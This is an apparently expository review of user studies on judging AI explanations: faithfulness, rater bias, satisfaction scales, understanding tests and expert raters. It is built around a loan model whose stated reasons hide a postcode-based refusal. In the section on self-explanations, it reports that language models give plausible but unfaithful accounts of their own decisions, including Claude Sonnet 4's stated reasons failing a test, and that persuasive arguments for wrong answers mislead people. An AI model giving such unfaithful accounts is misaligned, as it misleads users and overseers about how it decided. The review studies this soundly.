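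Participants were more likely to feel that they understood R1's process when they read V3's after-the-fact argument for the result than when they read R1's raw trace, although V3 had played no part in reaching the answers. The texts differed in readability as well as source, because a raw trace is harder to follow than a tidy argument. The trace may also not be faithful to R1's process.

### What a rater might still detect

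A credit officer with access to the bank's software could change the postcode, see the refusal become an approval and reject the explanation. She might also notice the swap after enough applicants, since model B would approve people with low incomes and high debts if they lived in the right postcodes. The swap argument therefore applies only to raters who cannot probe the model and who see few of its decisions, which describes most people in rating studies. When a rater does probe the model, the evidence comes from the probe, which researchers could run without collecting ratings.

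*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model would not need an explanation. This goes too far, since a person can know one useful fact about a model without understanding the rest. If the bank's letter gave the applicant's marital status as the reason for the refusal, an expert who knew that the model never receives marital status could rule that explanation out. But she could not confirm an explanation this way. "Low income and high debt" is a possible explanation for the refusal, but the model actually refused the application because of the postcode.

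Experts may also reject accounts that are true. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, discuss suppressor variables, which improve a model's predictions even though they are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can predict the disease more accurately from a patient's blood pressure if it also has her age. A physician who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might dismiss an explanation that cites age, even though the model used it.

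In their simplest example, a model must predict *Y* from two numbers: *X*₂, which is unrelated to *Y*, and *X*₁, which equals *Y* − *X*₂. The best linear model adds the two numbers to get *Y*. If *Y* is 1 and *X*₂ is 3, then *X*₁ is −2 and the sum is 1. The model gives both numbers the same weight, even though *X*₂ alone is useless for predicting *Y*.

Two careful experts could disagree about whether it is correct to say that *X*₂ influenced the prediction, even if both have the facts right. Editing only the *X*₂ entry in the model's input changes the output, but if *X*₂ changes in the world, *X*₁ changes with it and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define correctness separately for each purpose. They argue that even a faithful account of what a model does won't necessarily identify what is related to the outcome or what someone should change to affect it.

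One could also reply to the swap argument that faithfulness comes in degrees. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* makes this point for a different reason. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it must leave something out, and critics can always find a case where it fails. The paper calls a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and recommends measuring how faithful a method is for a given task or type of input.

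If model B relied partly on income and partly on the postcode, the bank's explanation would be partly faithful. Raters would still see the same text, so their ratings would be no more sensitive to the swap. Partial faithfulness also creates a problem for yes/no questions, because someone has to decide how much of an account must be right before it counts as correct.

### Ratings of explanations for right and wrong answers

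A rater's opinion of a decision can affect her rating of the explanation. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, measured how closely the two are related. Each of their 136 Prolific participants read eight short passages, each with a question and an answer. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and rated the quality and helpfulness of its explanation from 1 to 5. They were not told whether their judgments were right.

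The study compared seven kinds of explanation, and each participant saw at most one. Four kinds were highlighted words in the passage. Two of these came from calculations on the language model that had answered the question, one came from people explaining their own answers, and one marked the answer. The other three were written text: ChatGPT's explanations, people's explanations, and sentences that people had copied or paraphrased from the passage. Two groups saw no explanation. Pafla and colleagues told all participants that an AI had produced everything, to prevent bias for or against human work.

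The table gives the chi-squared statistic for each effect on the ratings.

| Rating | Effect of a right or wrong answer | Effect of the kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of highlights | 100.73 | 5.08 (not significant) |
| Helpfulness of highlights | 73.62 | 14.80 |
| Quality of text | 47.55 | 0.31 (not significant) |
| Helpfulness of text | 44.76 | 0.15 (not significant) |

If only chance were at work, values in the middle column would average 1, and those in the right-hand column would average 3 for highlights and 2 for text. The evidence that ratings depended on the answer is therefore very strong, while the kind of explanation had a clear effect only on the helpfulness of highlights. These statistics measure the strength of the evidence, not how many points the ratings moved. Pafla and colleagues report one difference in points, with highlights made by people scoring 1.2 points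 higher for helpfulness than those from integrated gradients, one of the two methods that used the model.

Participants may have marked down explanations of wrong answers because the answers were wrong or because they recognised a bad argument. Every explanation supported the answer it came with, so an explanation of a wrong answer argued for something false or pointed to the wrong part of the passage. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to keep the explanation the same and change only whether the answer was right, which is hard to do when the explanation is about the answer.

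On either reading, the ratings don't measure faithfulness. When a model gives a wrong answer, faithful highlights would show the words that led to the error, and a participant looking for support for the answer could reasonably call those highlights unhelpful. Participants found the human highlights more helpful, although these had nothing to do with how the model worked. Pafla and colleagues suspect that raters compare highlights with the words they would have chosen themselves. They noticed themselves doing this while preparing the study, and were disappointed when a method highlighted other words.

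Participants accepted 95% of the AI's right answers, but also 48% of its wrong ones. Those who found the explanations more helpful tended to judge the answers less accurately (a correlation of −0.26), as did those who trusted the AI more (−0.38). Since half the answers were wrong, distrusting the AI helped participants more in this study than it would with a more accurate system. No kind of explanation made participants reliably better or worse at judging answers than having none, though Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to detect slight differences.

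### When a language model explains its own answer

In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues call self-explanations highly plausible but "questionably faithful", even though the same model produces both the decision and the account of it.

They point out that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, and that this process has no access to information about how the answer was produced. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision that researchers wanted to understand. Finally, language models tend to agree with users and to make things up, and both tendencies can produce a coherent reason that had nothing to do with the decision. Researchers therefore have to test self-explanations instead of assuming that they are accurate, although these problems don't show that any particular self-explanation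 is false. In the religion experiment, Claude Sonnet 4's stated reasons failed such a test.

Two experiments show that people can find a language model's argument for a wrong answer persuasive. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite them as evidence that people often find self-explanations persuasive even when the model is wrong, but the models in these experiments were not explaining their own decisions.

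In the first experiment in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) chose one right and one wrong answer to each of 100 common-sense questions and had the language model GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against each answer. People rated the plausibility of the answers, not the arguments, on a scale from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). An argument in favour of a wrong answer raised its average rating by 0.47 points on questions about social situations and by 0.45 on more general ones, compared with ratings from an earlier study without arguments.

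Arguments in favour of right answers lowered those answers' ratings by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that people who read an argument that an obvious answer is "plausible" take it to mean the answer is only plausible. Right answers still scored about a point higher than wrong ones.

The ratings without arguments came from a separate study, so it is safer to compare the new ratings with each other. Wrong answers to the social questions had an average rating of 2.81 with an argument in favour and 1.85 with an argument against. For the general questions, the averages were 2.86 and 1.96. The direction of the argument therefore changed the average rating by nearly a full point, even though people could have answered these questions from everyday experience.

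Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested harder material. They gave each of 205 participants 40 questions from a range of academic and professional subjects, with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose its main basis. They chose the explanation in about 65% of cases, and in those cases trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they chose their own prior knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

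Fan and colleagues had a language model write the explanations to be persuasive and removed the least trustworthy ones beforehand, so the results show what can happen when someone sets out to mislead people, and ordinary explanations may be less convincing. Participants weren't randomly assigned to rely on their knowledge or on the explanation, and those who already knew an answer would naturally say they had relied on what they knew. The figures therefore don't measure how much training in a subject would protect someone from being misled.

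Prior knowledge helped participants judge whether the answer was right, which is only one meaning of "correct". It could not have helped them judge an account of how the model had reached the answer, because there was none. The researchers had chosen the answer themselves and asked the model to justify it.

### Why deletion tests are in dispute

If raters cannot judge faithfulness, an alternative is to test the model by deleting whatever the explanation cites, as in the comprehensiveness formula. If the decision stays the same, that counts against the explanation.

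*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* identifies three assumptions behind this and other kinds of faithfulness test and leaves open whether they are true. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three are false for language models.

- **Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.** But even one language model can give different answers, and different explanations, when it receives the same prompt twice.
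- **A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.** But a language model may change its answer because someone removed a comma, so inputs that look the same to a person may not be similar for the model.
- **Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.** Deletion tests rely on this most directly. But a language model can fill a gap with what it learned in training, and some continue to label a text as positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses a feeling. Deletion can also make a text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer.

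In the loan case, a language model given no debt figure might treat the applicant's debt as average and still refuse her, or refuse her because the form is incomplete. The test would then count against the explanation, even if the debt had caused the original refusal.

The objection about varying answers is the easiest to meet, since researchers can run each version many times and compare how often the model refuses. The objection about filled gaps is less clear-cut. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that an unchanged answer can be evidence that the explanation was unfaithful, because a model that can label a film review without the emotional words may never have relied on them. The deletion test alone cannot show whether the model relied on those words when they were present. The hardest problem is that a model given an application with parts deleted is deciding a different case from the one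 the explanation was about.

Arcuschin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by rewriting the application instead of deleting information from it, but their method has other weaknesses. A language model wrote the variations and sometimes produced unlikely people, such as a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia. Language models also judged whether an explanation had cited a given reason. The method can find influences that an explanation leaves out, but it doesn't confirm that the cited reasons mattered.

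Testing how well people perform with explanations doesn't show whether the explanations describe the model accurately either. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

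### Explanations as arguments to check

In response to these difficulties, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people could treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate instead of as reports on the model. In medicine, for example, a language model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The explanation would be valuable if it revealed assumptions, doubts or alternatives that the doctor might have missed.

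They also set a limit, saying that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". In their view, a useful explanation must still be faithful. This fits poorly with the proposal, since a doctor can check an argument about a diagnosis without knowing how the model produced it.

Whether the limit applies depends on what the person is going to do. A credit officer deciding whether to approve the loan can check the income and debt against the applicant's records and judge for herself whether they justify a refusal, so it doesn't matter to her that the model based its decision on the postcode. But an applicant about to spend her savings on paying off the debt, or a regulator looking for discrimination, needs to know what the model did, and a good argument for the refusal could mislead either of them.

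In their exam study, Palod and colleagues tested arguments for and against an answer, with 25 participants in each group. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| R1's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
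| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |

They conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support this less firmly. The reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly overall. With about 100 wrong answers per group, a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

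Two-sided arguments may also lower people's confidence in right answers. When Palta and colleagues showed people both arguments, ratings of right answers fell by 0.75 points on the social questions and 0.65 on the general ones, while ratings of wrong answers barely changed. People had been fairly sure of the right answers, and the argument against gave them a reason to doubt. Palod and colleagues' participants mostly could not solve the exam problems themselves, so they had less confidence to lose, but they also would have struggled to check the arguments.

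## Meaningfulness, satisfaction and tests of understanding

Raters who call an explanation meaningful usually mean that it makes sense to them. For example, a loan applicant reads that she was refused because her income is too low for her debt. She follows the reasoning, so she rates the explanation as meaningful. She is reporting a feeling of understanding, which she may have even if she couldn't use what she read.

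Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the word a stricter sense. Their report for NIST, the US standards institute, proposes that an explainable system should:

- give reasons for its outputs ("explanation");
- give reasons that the intended recipients understand ("meaningful");
- give reasons that correctly reflect how it produced the output ("explanation accuracy");
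- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough ("knowledge limits").

Under this definition, the applicant must understand the explanation, not just believe that she does. Meaningfulness is also separate from accuracy. If a bank refuses her because of her postcode but tells her the reason was her income, its explanation is meaningful but inaccurate.

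Phillips and colleagues point out that a full account of a system may be too hard for most readers to follow, while a short one leaves a lot out. A neuroscientist describes the same finding differently to a colleague, a student and a friend. Calling an explanation meaningful therefore makes little sense without saying to whom, and even one person's judgment may change as she gains experience.

People's explanations don't always meet this standard either. Phillips and colleagues cite research that found most types of explanation forensic scientists give to juries were misleading or easily confused. They judge such explanations by whether listeners reach the conclusion the speaker intended, and whether listeners agree with each other about what it was. Researchers could test the bank's letter the same way by asking ten applicants to write down what it means. They would learn more from those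 answers than from having the applicants tick "meaningful".

The NIST report lists several ways to measure meaningfulness. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts how the output would change if the input were different. Researchers can also time people on a task and count their errors, or collect ratings, for example with the Satisfaction Scale.

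But a prediction test measures more than meaningfulness. If the applicant believes the bank's letter, she will predict that a neighbour with a good income and no debt will get a loan. If the model rejects him because of his postcode, her prediction is wrong even though she understood the letter. A poor score can therefore mean that an explanation was confusing or that it was false.

### Feeling that one understands

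Psychologists have long known that people overestimate how well they understand things, a tendency that *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes as the "illusion of explanatory depth". It also describes "knowledge shields", the arguments learners use to protect an oversimplified idea from correction. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), a study of explainer videos, adds that a person has an illusion only if what she believes about her understanding differs from her actual understanding. Researchers therefore have to measure both, since a confident rater may be right about how well she understands.

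*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that lay people consistently rated their own understanding lower once they had to apply it. Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*. Their 271 participants studied software that picks a restaurant for five friends from the friends' ratings. It might choose the restaurant with the highest total, the highest minimum rating, or the most ratings above 3. Participants saw no explanation, a sentence, or a sentence with a bar chart. After six practice cases, they rated their understanding, answered six test questions and rated it again.

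On average, participants answered 72% of the test questions correctly and gave their own understanding a final rating of 5.5 on a seven-point scale. Neither average differed significantly between the three explanation groups. People who got no explanation had still seen the friends' ratings and the software's earlier choices, which may have been enough to work out the rule, so the result doesn't show that explanations are useless.

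A lower rating after a test suggests people had been overconfident, but they may also have changed their idea of what good understanding is. In *Better Together?* (2024), most of the novices gave their understanding the same rating before and after they read explanations of an AI system, yet said in their own words that it had improved. They said the explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they now judged themselves by a higher standard. Self-ratings can therefore fail to rise even when people have learned something.

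*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how self-ratings depend on faithfulness. The researchers told 200 people that an AI was sorting wavy lines into two classes. An added peak or valley determined each line's class and was hidden among random bumps of about the same size. A coloured band supposedly marked the part of the line that the AI had used. Depending on the group, the band covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision for 20 more lines without feedback.

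| Overlap with the true region | Predictions correct (50% by guessing) | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants also rated the explanations on five items from the Satisfaction Scale, and their ratings correlated with their accuracy only in the group that saw fully correct explanations. The analysis was exploratory, so another study should repeat it. If the result holds, a favourable rating is evidence of understanding only when the explanation is faithful, and raters usually can't tell whether an explanation is faithful.

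The last column also shows a limit of prediction tests. Some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. Some of them may have recognised the peaks and valleys without being able to describe them. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that users can state a model's rule, and researchers who need to know this should ask users directly.

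### Empty explanations for chess moves and pensions

Researchers use the word "placebic", after the placebo, for empty explanations such as "your application did not qualify". The term comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found in 1978 that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested whether people rate empty explanations lower than useful ones. They taught paid online workers two chess tactics, the fork (attacking two pieces at once) and the pin (trapping a piece that shields a more valuable one). When a participant chose a wrong move in practice, the software recommended the right one. One group received only the recommendation. Another also received an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third received what the researchers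 call an actionable explanation, which contains information people can reuse, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote all the explanations.

Everyone then solved up to five test puzzles without help. The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so a person who needed two moves and 32 seconds scored 1/√64, or 0.125.

| Explanation | Average practice score | Average test score | People who answered the questionnaire |
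|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | 29 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 | 32 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 | 35 |

On the test, people who had received actionable explanations did significantly better than those given empty ones (p = 0.024), but their lead over the group without explanations was not significant. The group with empty explanations had the highest average in practice and the lowest on the test, so measuring only the practice session would have led to the wrong conclusion.

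In a questionnaire, participants rated their satisfaction with the practice session, their satisfaction with the software and the explanatory power of its explanations. None of these ratings differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.50, 0.85 and 0.21). If anything, participants rated the explanatory power of actionable explanations lower.

Several features of the study weaken this result. Each explanation briefly blurred the rest of the screen, and Shymanski and colleagues suspect that this annoyed people. The questionnaire also appears to have asked the group without explanations how good the explanations were. Before comparing test scores, the researchers dropped 163 of the 371 attempts that were unfinished, too slow or contained more than ten mistakes. They kept about 56% of attempts in every group, so the exclusions were balanced, but an attempt with many mistakes is also evidence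 that someone hadn't learned the tactic. With only 96 respondents, the questionnaire could also have missed a real difference in satisfaction.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a separate experiment that deals with the last problem. It has the same researchers and three conditions as the chess study, but different participants and a different task. The 189 participants, 63 in each group, chose the age at which hypothetical Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. An empty explanation might say that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money. The actionable version said that the person would live a long time and should therefore claim later, for higher monthly payments.

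On the test, people who had received actionable explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 2.87 years for those given no explanations and 3.05 years for those given empty ones. Again they did significantly better than the group with empty explanations, but not the group with none (p = 0.07). However, they earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than both other groups.

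This time the researchers also tested whether ratings were equivalent, which they defined as differing by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. Ratings of satisfaction with the software met this criterion, though narrowly (p = 0.048). The researchers could not show that ratings of explanatory power were either different or equivalent. The two experiments therefore show that people can like an assistant equally well whether or not its explanations teach them anything. They do not establish whether people would notice the difference if asked directly how much an explanation had helped.

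Some ratings did correlate with performance. People with smaller errors gave higher ratings to the practice session (a correlation of −0.39 between error and rating) and to the explanations' power (−0.32). But the test showed people their errors and bonus after every answer, so those who rated the practice highly may simply have been pleased with their results. Researchers who want participants' opinions of the explanations should collect them before participants learn how well they did.

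### Guessing what a game-playing program wants

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared real explanation methods instead of empty text. The researchers trained four programs to play the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. One program was rewarded for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, another for surviving and the last for losing a life quickly. The 100 participants saw a situation from the game and an explanation of the program's behaviour, and had to identify the program's goal. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, then rated how easy the task had been and how well the explanation had helped them understand the goal.

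| Explanation | Goals identified (25% by guessing) | Ease (1 to 5) | Understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the program in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Highlighted parts of the screen | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The sentence about the next action received almost the same rating for understanding as the video, but participants who read it did little better than guessing. Participants who saw the reward forecast had the second-highest accuracy but gave it the lowest ratings. Participants who were "very confident" in their answers were right 60% of the time after watching a video, but only 21% of the time after reading the sentence.

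Testing participants on the program's goal was fair, even though they had been told only about its next move, because the rating question was also about the goal. A participant could understand the sentence about the next move completely without learning the goal, so those who gave it a high rating were wrong about what it had taught them.

Towers and colleagues also found no correlation between individual participants' ratings of ease or understanding and their accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between explanations because, with only four questions per explanation, luck affects each person's score enough to hide a modest correlation.

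### Clear explanations that people misread

An explanation can be faithful and easy to follow and still leave people with false beliefs, because readers add conclusions of their own. If the applicant is told that the bank would have approved her loan had she earned €30,000, she may conclude that income mattered more to the model than anything else. The explanation doesn't support that conclusion, since other changes might have worked just as well.

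Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured this kind of mistake. They used two models simple enough to read directly, so they could be sure that every explanation was faithful. The models predicted a person's risk of disease from measurements such as glucose. Each of 200 participants saw four explanations:

- a chart of how important each measurement was overall;
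- a map of how the prediction changed as two measurements varied;
- a counterfactual;
- the model itself, as a diagram or an equation.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the importance chart showed how much the model relied on insulin but not whether more insulin raised or lowered the predicted risk, so the right answer to a statement about the direction of insulin's effect was "cannot infer".

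Participants judged the settled statement correctly 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They did much worse on the open statements, where the best result was 39%, with the counterfactual. Participants also rated the map and the chart as easier to understand than the other two.

When the explanation was the chart or the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one. For statements that could be judged from the explanation, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly, and this held for all four explanations. A rater's confidence may therefore be misplaced when she infers more than the explanation supports.

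Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more likely people are to over-interpret it. Their data support this only in part. People recognised the limits of the counterfactual significantly more often than those of the two easy explanations, the chart and the map. But the model itself was the hardest to understand, and people did not recognise its limits significantly more often than those of the chart or the map. People may also be reluctant to answer "cannot infer" in a test. They chose it for about two of the eight questions, although it was the right answer to four.

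To find these errors, researchers have to ask about something the explanation leaves out. A rating such as "easy to understand" could not have revealed them.

### When a change of task reversed the preference

The studies above compare ratings with tests and assume the tests are sound. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had questioned both kinds of measure in an influential earlier study, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They had people predict an AI's decisions in one experiment and make their own decisions with the AI's help in another.

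In both experiments, the task was to judge from photographs of 24 plates of food whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly for 75% of the plates and explained its answers either by showing four similar plates of known fat content or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Some explanations contained mistakes. In one, the AI had misidentified apples and beets as avocados and bacon.

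In the prediction experiment, participants learned the true fat content of each plate and predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers recruited 200 people online and kept 183 after excluding those who failed common-sense questions such as what colour the sky is. Each participant saw 12 plates with each of the two kinds of explanation.

After each plate, participants answered yes or no to the statement that the AI had based its decision on appropriate examples or ingredients. They said yes for 83% of the explanations with similar plates and 79% of those with ingredient lists, a significant difference. When the examples or ingredients were wrong, they said yes less often, but still 47% and 50% of the time. If a quarter of the explanations were wrong, these figures imply that participants approved about 95% and 89% of the correct ones.

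Participants trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates, and 62% said they would prefer that version for judging the fat content of food. Participants also found that version less mentally demanding. But they predicted the AI's decisions with the same 64% accuracy in both versions.

For the decision experiment, the researchers recruited 113 new people and kept 102. These participants didn't know the fat content and had to judge it. Eighteen worked alone, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations of both kinds. People working alone were right 46% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only recommendations and 74% for those who also saw explanations.

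| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI (183 people)** | | |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding for themselves (65 people)** | | |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The preference reversed among people who had to make their own decisions: they preferred the ingredient lists, trusted them more and found them more helpful. Yet they were significantly better at overruling the AI's mistakes when it showed similar plates. Their ratings of how well they understood its recommendations didn't differ between the two kinds of explanation.

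Performance on the prediction task did not differ between versions, so a developer who relied on that task would have missed that similar plates helped people catch errors. A developer who went by the preferences of people doing the real task would have chosen the ingredient lists, even though people caught fewer errors with them.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in attention. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's decision from it, so they prefer the explanation that takes less effort. People making a decision can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that many did this with the ingredient lists, and that the lists made the AI seem more competent because they looked harder to work through.

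A third study gives this account some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction experiment had. Talking about the explanations may have made them more attentive, but such a small and unusual group could also have differed for other reasons.

The two online experiments differed in more than the task, because the explanations in the decision experiment also stated the AI's recommendation. But the researchers repeated both with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. People's preference for ingredient lists did them no significant harm overall, because the difference between the two explanations appeared only when the AI was wrong. Participants who saw explanations were correct about as often as the AI was on its own. The choice between the two explanations would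 matter more with an AI that made more mistakes or more serious ones.

The same doubt applies to the tests with wavy lines and *Ms. Pac-Man*. They show what people can learn from an explanation when they have to study it, but a busy credit officer may not read it at all.

### Fraud analysts and the cost of a mistake

Two studies with professional fraud analysts show how much the details of a realistic test matter. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), three analysts reviewed past orders from an online shop and decided which were fraudulent. They saw the order data alone, the data with a model's risk score, or the data with the score and an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter. Each of these methods estimates how much individual facts about an order raised or lowered its score. The researchers measured accuracy, the share of frauds caught, the share of good orders wrongly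 declined, and time. They attributed a statistically significant increase in accuracy to the explanations.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the study with the same three analysts under conditions closer to their real job. Fraudulent orders made up 15% of the new sample, the actual rate, instead of half. Analysts could now pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they do at work, and they reviewed 500 orders in each condition instead of 200 or 300.

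The researchers also changed the main outcome from accuracy to the percentage of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. They valued a good order at four times its price, because a satisfied customer would probably spend another three times that price in the future. Wrongly declining a good order cost 0.8 times its price (0.5 + 0.1 × 3), because it carried a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future spending. Approving a fraudulent order cost three times its price.

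Two analysts can be equally accurate but lose different amounts of money. Suppose each reviews the same 100 orders of $100, of which 15 are fraudulent and the 85 good ones are worth $34,000. If one wrongly declines ten good orders and the other approves ten frauds, both are 90% accurate, but the first loses $800, or 2.4% of the value of the good orders, and the second loses $3,000, or 8.8%.

| What the analysts saw | Possible revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per order |
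|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| … with TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 |
| … with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 |
| … with LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| … with randomly chosen facts | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 |
| … with irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 |

The explanations didn't significantly reduce lost revenue, and two of the three methods slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per order. But the share of decisions analysts were "sure" of was more than ten percentage points higher with explanations than with the score alone.

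The new outcome measure only partly explains why the conclusion changed. The explanations no longer improved accuracy either, so the realistic fraud rate, the option to escalate or the larger sample may also have contributed. The choice of outcome mattered more for the risk score, which raised accuracy by about six points without significantly reducing lost revenue. The score mostly helped analysts approve good orders, where mistakes cost less.

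The last two rows of the table are for sham explanations, which cited random facts or useless ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Analysts rated these much lower than the real explanations, whereas the novices in the chess and pension studies were about equally satisfied with the software whether its explanations were empty or useful. The analysts' ratings reflected a real difference in content, but in this job their decisions were about as good with the sham explanations as with the real ones.

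The order of the conditions makes them harder to compare. With only three analysts, the researchers couldn't assign different people to different conditions, so all three worked through them in sequence, from data to score to explanations. Among the explanations, TreeSHAP came first and the sham ones came last. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they saw the sham ones. Part of the rise in confidence after the early conditions could have come from practice.

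### Why satisfaction may still matter

Satisfaction still has some value as a measure, because an explanation can't help people who refuse to read it. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI's explanations in real work. The fraud analysts may be an example, if they stopped reading the sham explanations because they thought poorly of them. A method that scores well in a laboratory, where participants have to read everything, could fail in an office because people ignore its explanations.

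Satisfaction can also be a goal in its own right. Phillips and colleagues open their report with the story of one author's father, who had cancer. His oncologist described the treatment options, answered his questions and explained his part in the treatment. He felt like a partner, with some control over what happened, and he trusted the treatment. The explanation arguably succeeded even if he learned too little to pass an exam in oncology. Someone refused a loan may likewise care whether the bank dealt with her openly, even if she never applies again.

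This is a good reason to measure satisfaction. But to find out whether credit officers will read explanations, researchers should ask officers who are reviewing real applications, because the food experiments show that people can prefer one explanation when they study it and another when they have a decision to make. Better still, researchers could record how often officers open the explanations a month after the software is introduced.

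A high rating isn't enough if the aim is to treat applicants with respect, because people can be satisfied with an assistant whose explanations contain no information. An applicant might feel better after a polite letter that gives no usable reason, but she would not know which figure to check or whether she had grounds to complain.

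## Expert and novice raters compared

The fraud analysts gave sham explanations lower ratings, while the novices in the chess and pension studies did not clearly do so. Experts may be better judges of explanations, but the difference could also have arisen because the analysts were doing their own job and the novices were earning a few dollars online. Expertise also covers several kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one kind without the others.

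### Three kinds of expertise

Suppose a bank explains a refused loan with a bar chart showing how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the model's score. A credit officer knows from her expertise in lending whether low income is a good reason to refuse a loan of this size. A machine-learning engineer can check whether income is one of the model's inputs.

Reading the chart takes expertise in the format. If the bar for income is labelled 0.4, that number may be in units of the model's internal score rather than a 40% share of the refusal. Someone who uses these charts every day knows this, but an engineer who has never worked with one may not, and nor may a credit officer.

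The table lists questions that each kind of expertise helps a rater to answer.

| Judgment | Subject | Machine learning | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Is low income a good reason to refuse this loan? | Does the model receive income at all? | Does the chart present income as a cause or just as a fact on file? |
| Sufficient | Could another credit officer reach the same decision from it? | Which test would show whether the model could? | Does this kind of chart leave out smaller factors? |
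| Correct | Was the refusal right, and do the stated facts look plausible? | Which test would show whether income drove the refusal? | Does the bank's letter match the chart? |
| Meaningful | Does it make sense to credit officers? | Does it make sense to engineers? | Which mistakes do readers tend to make? |

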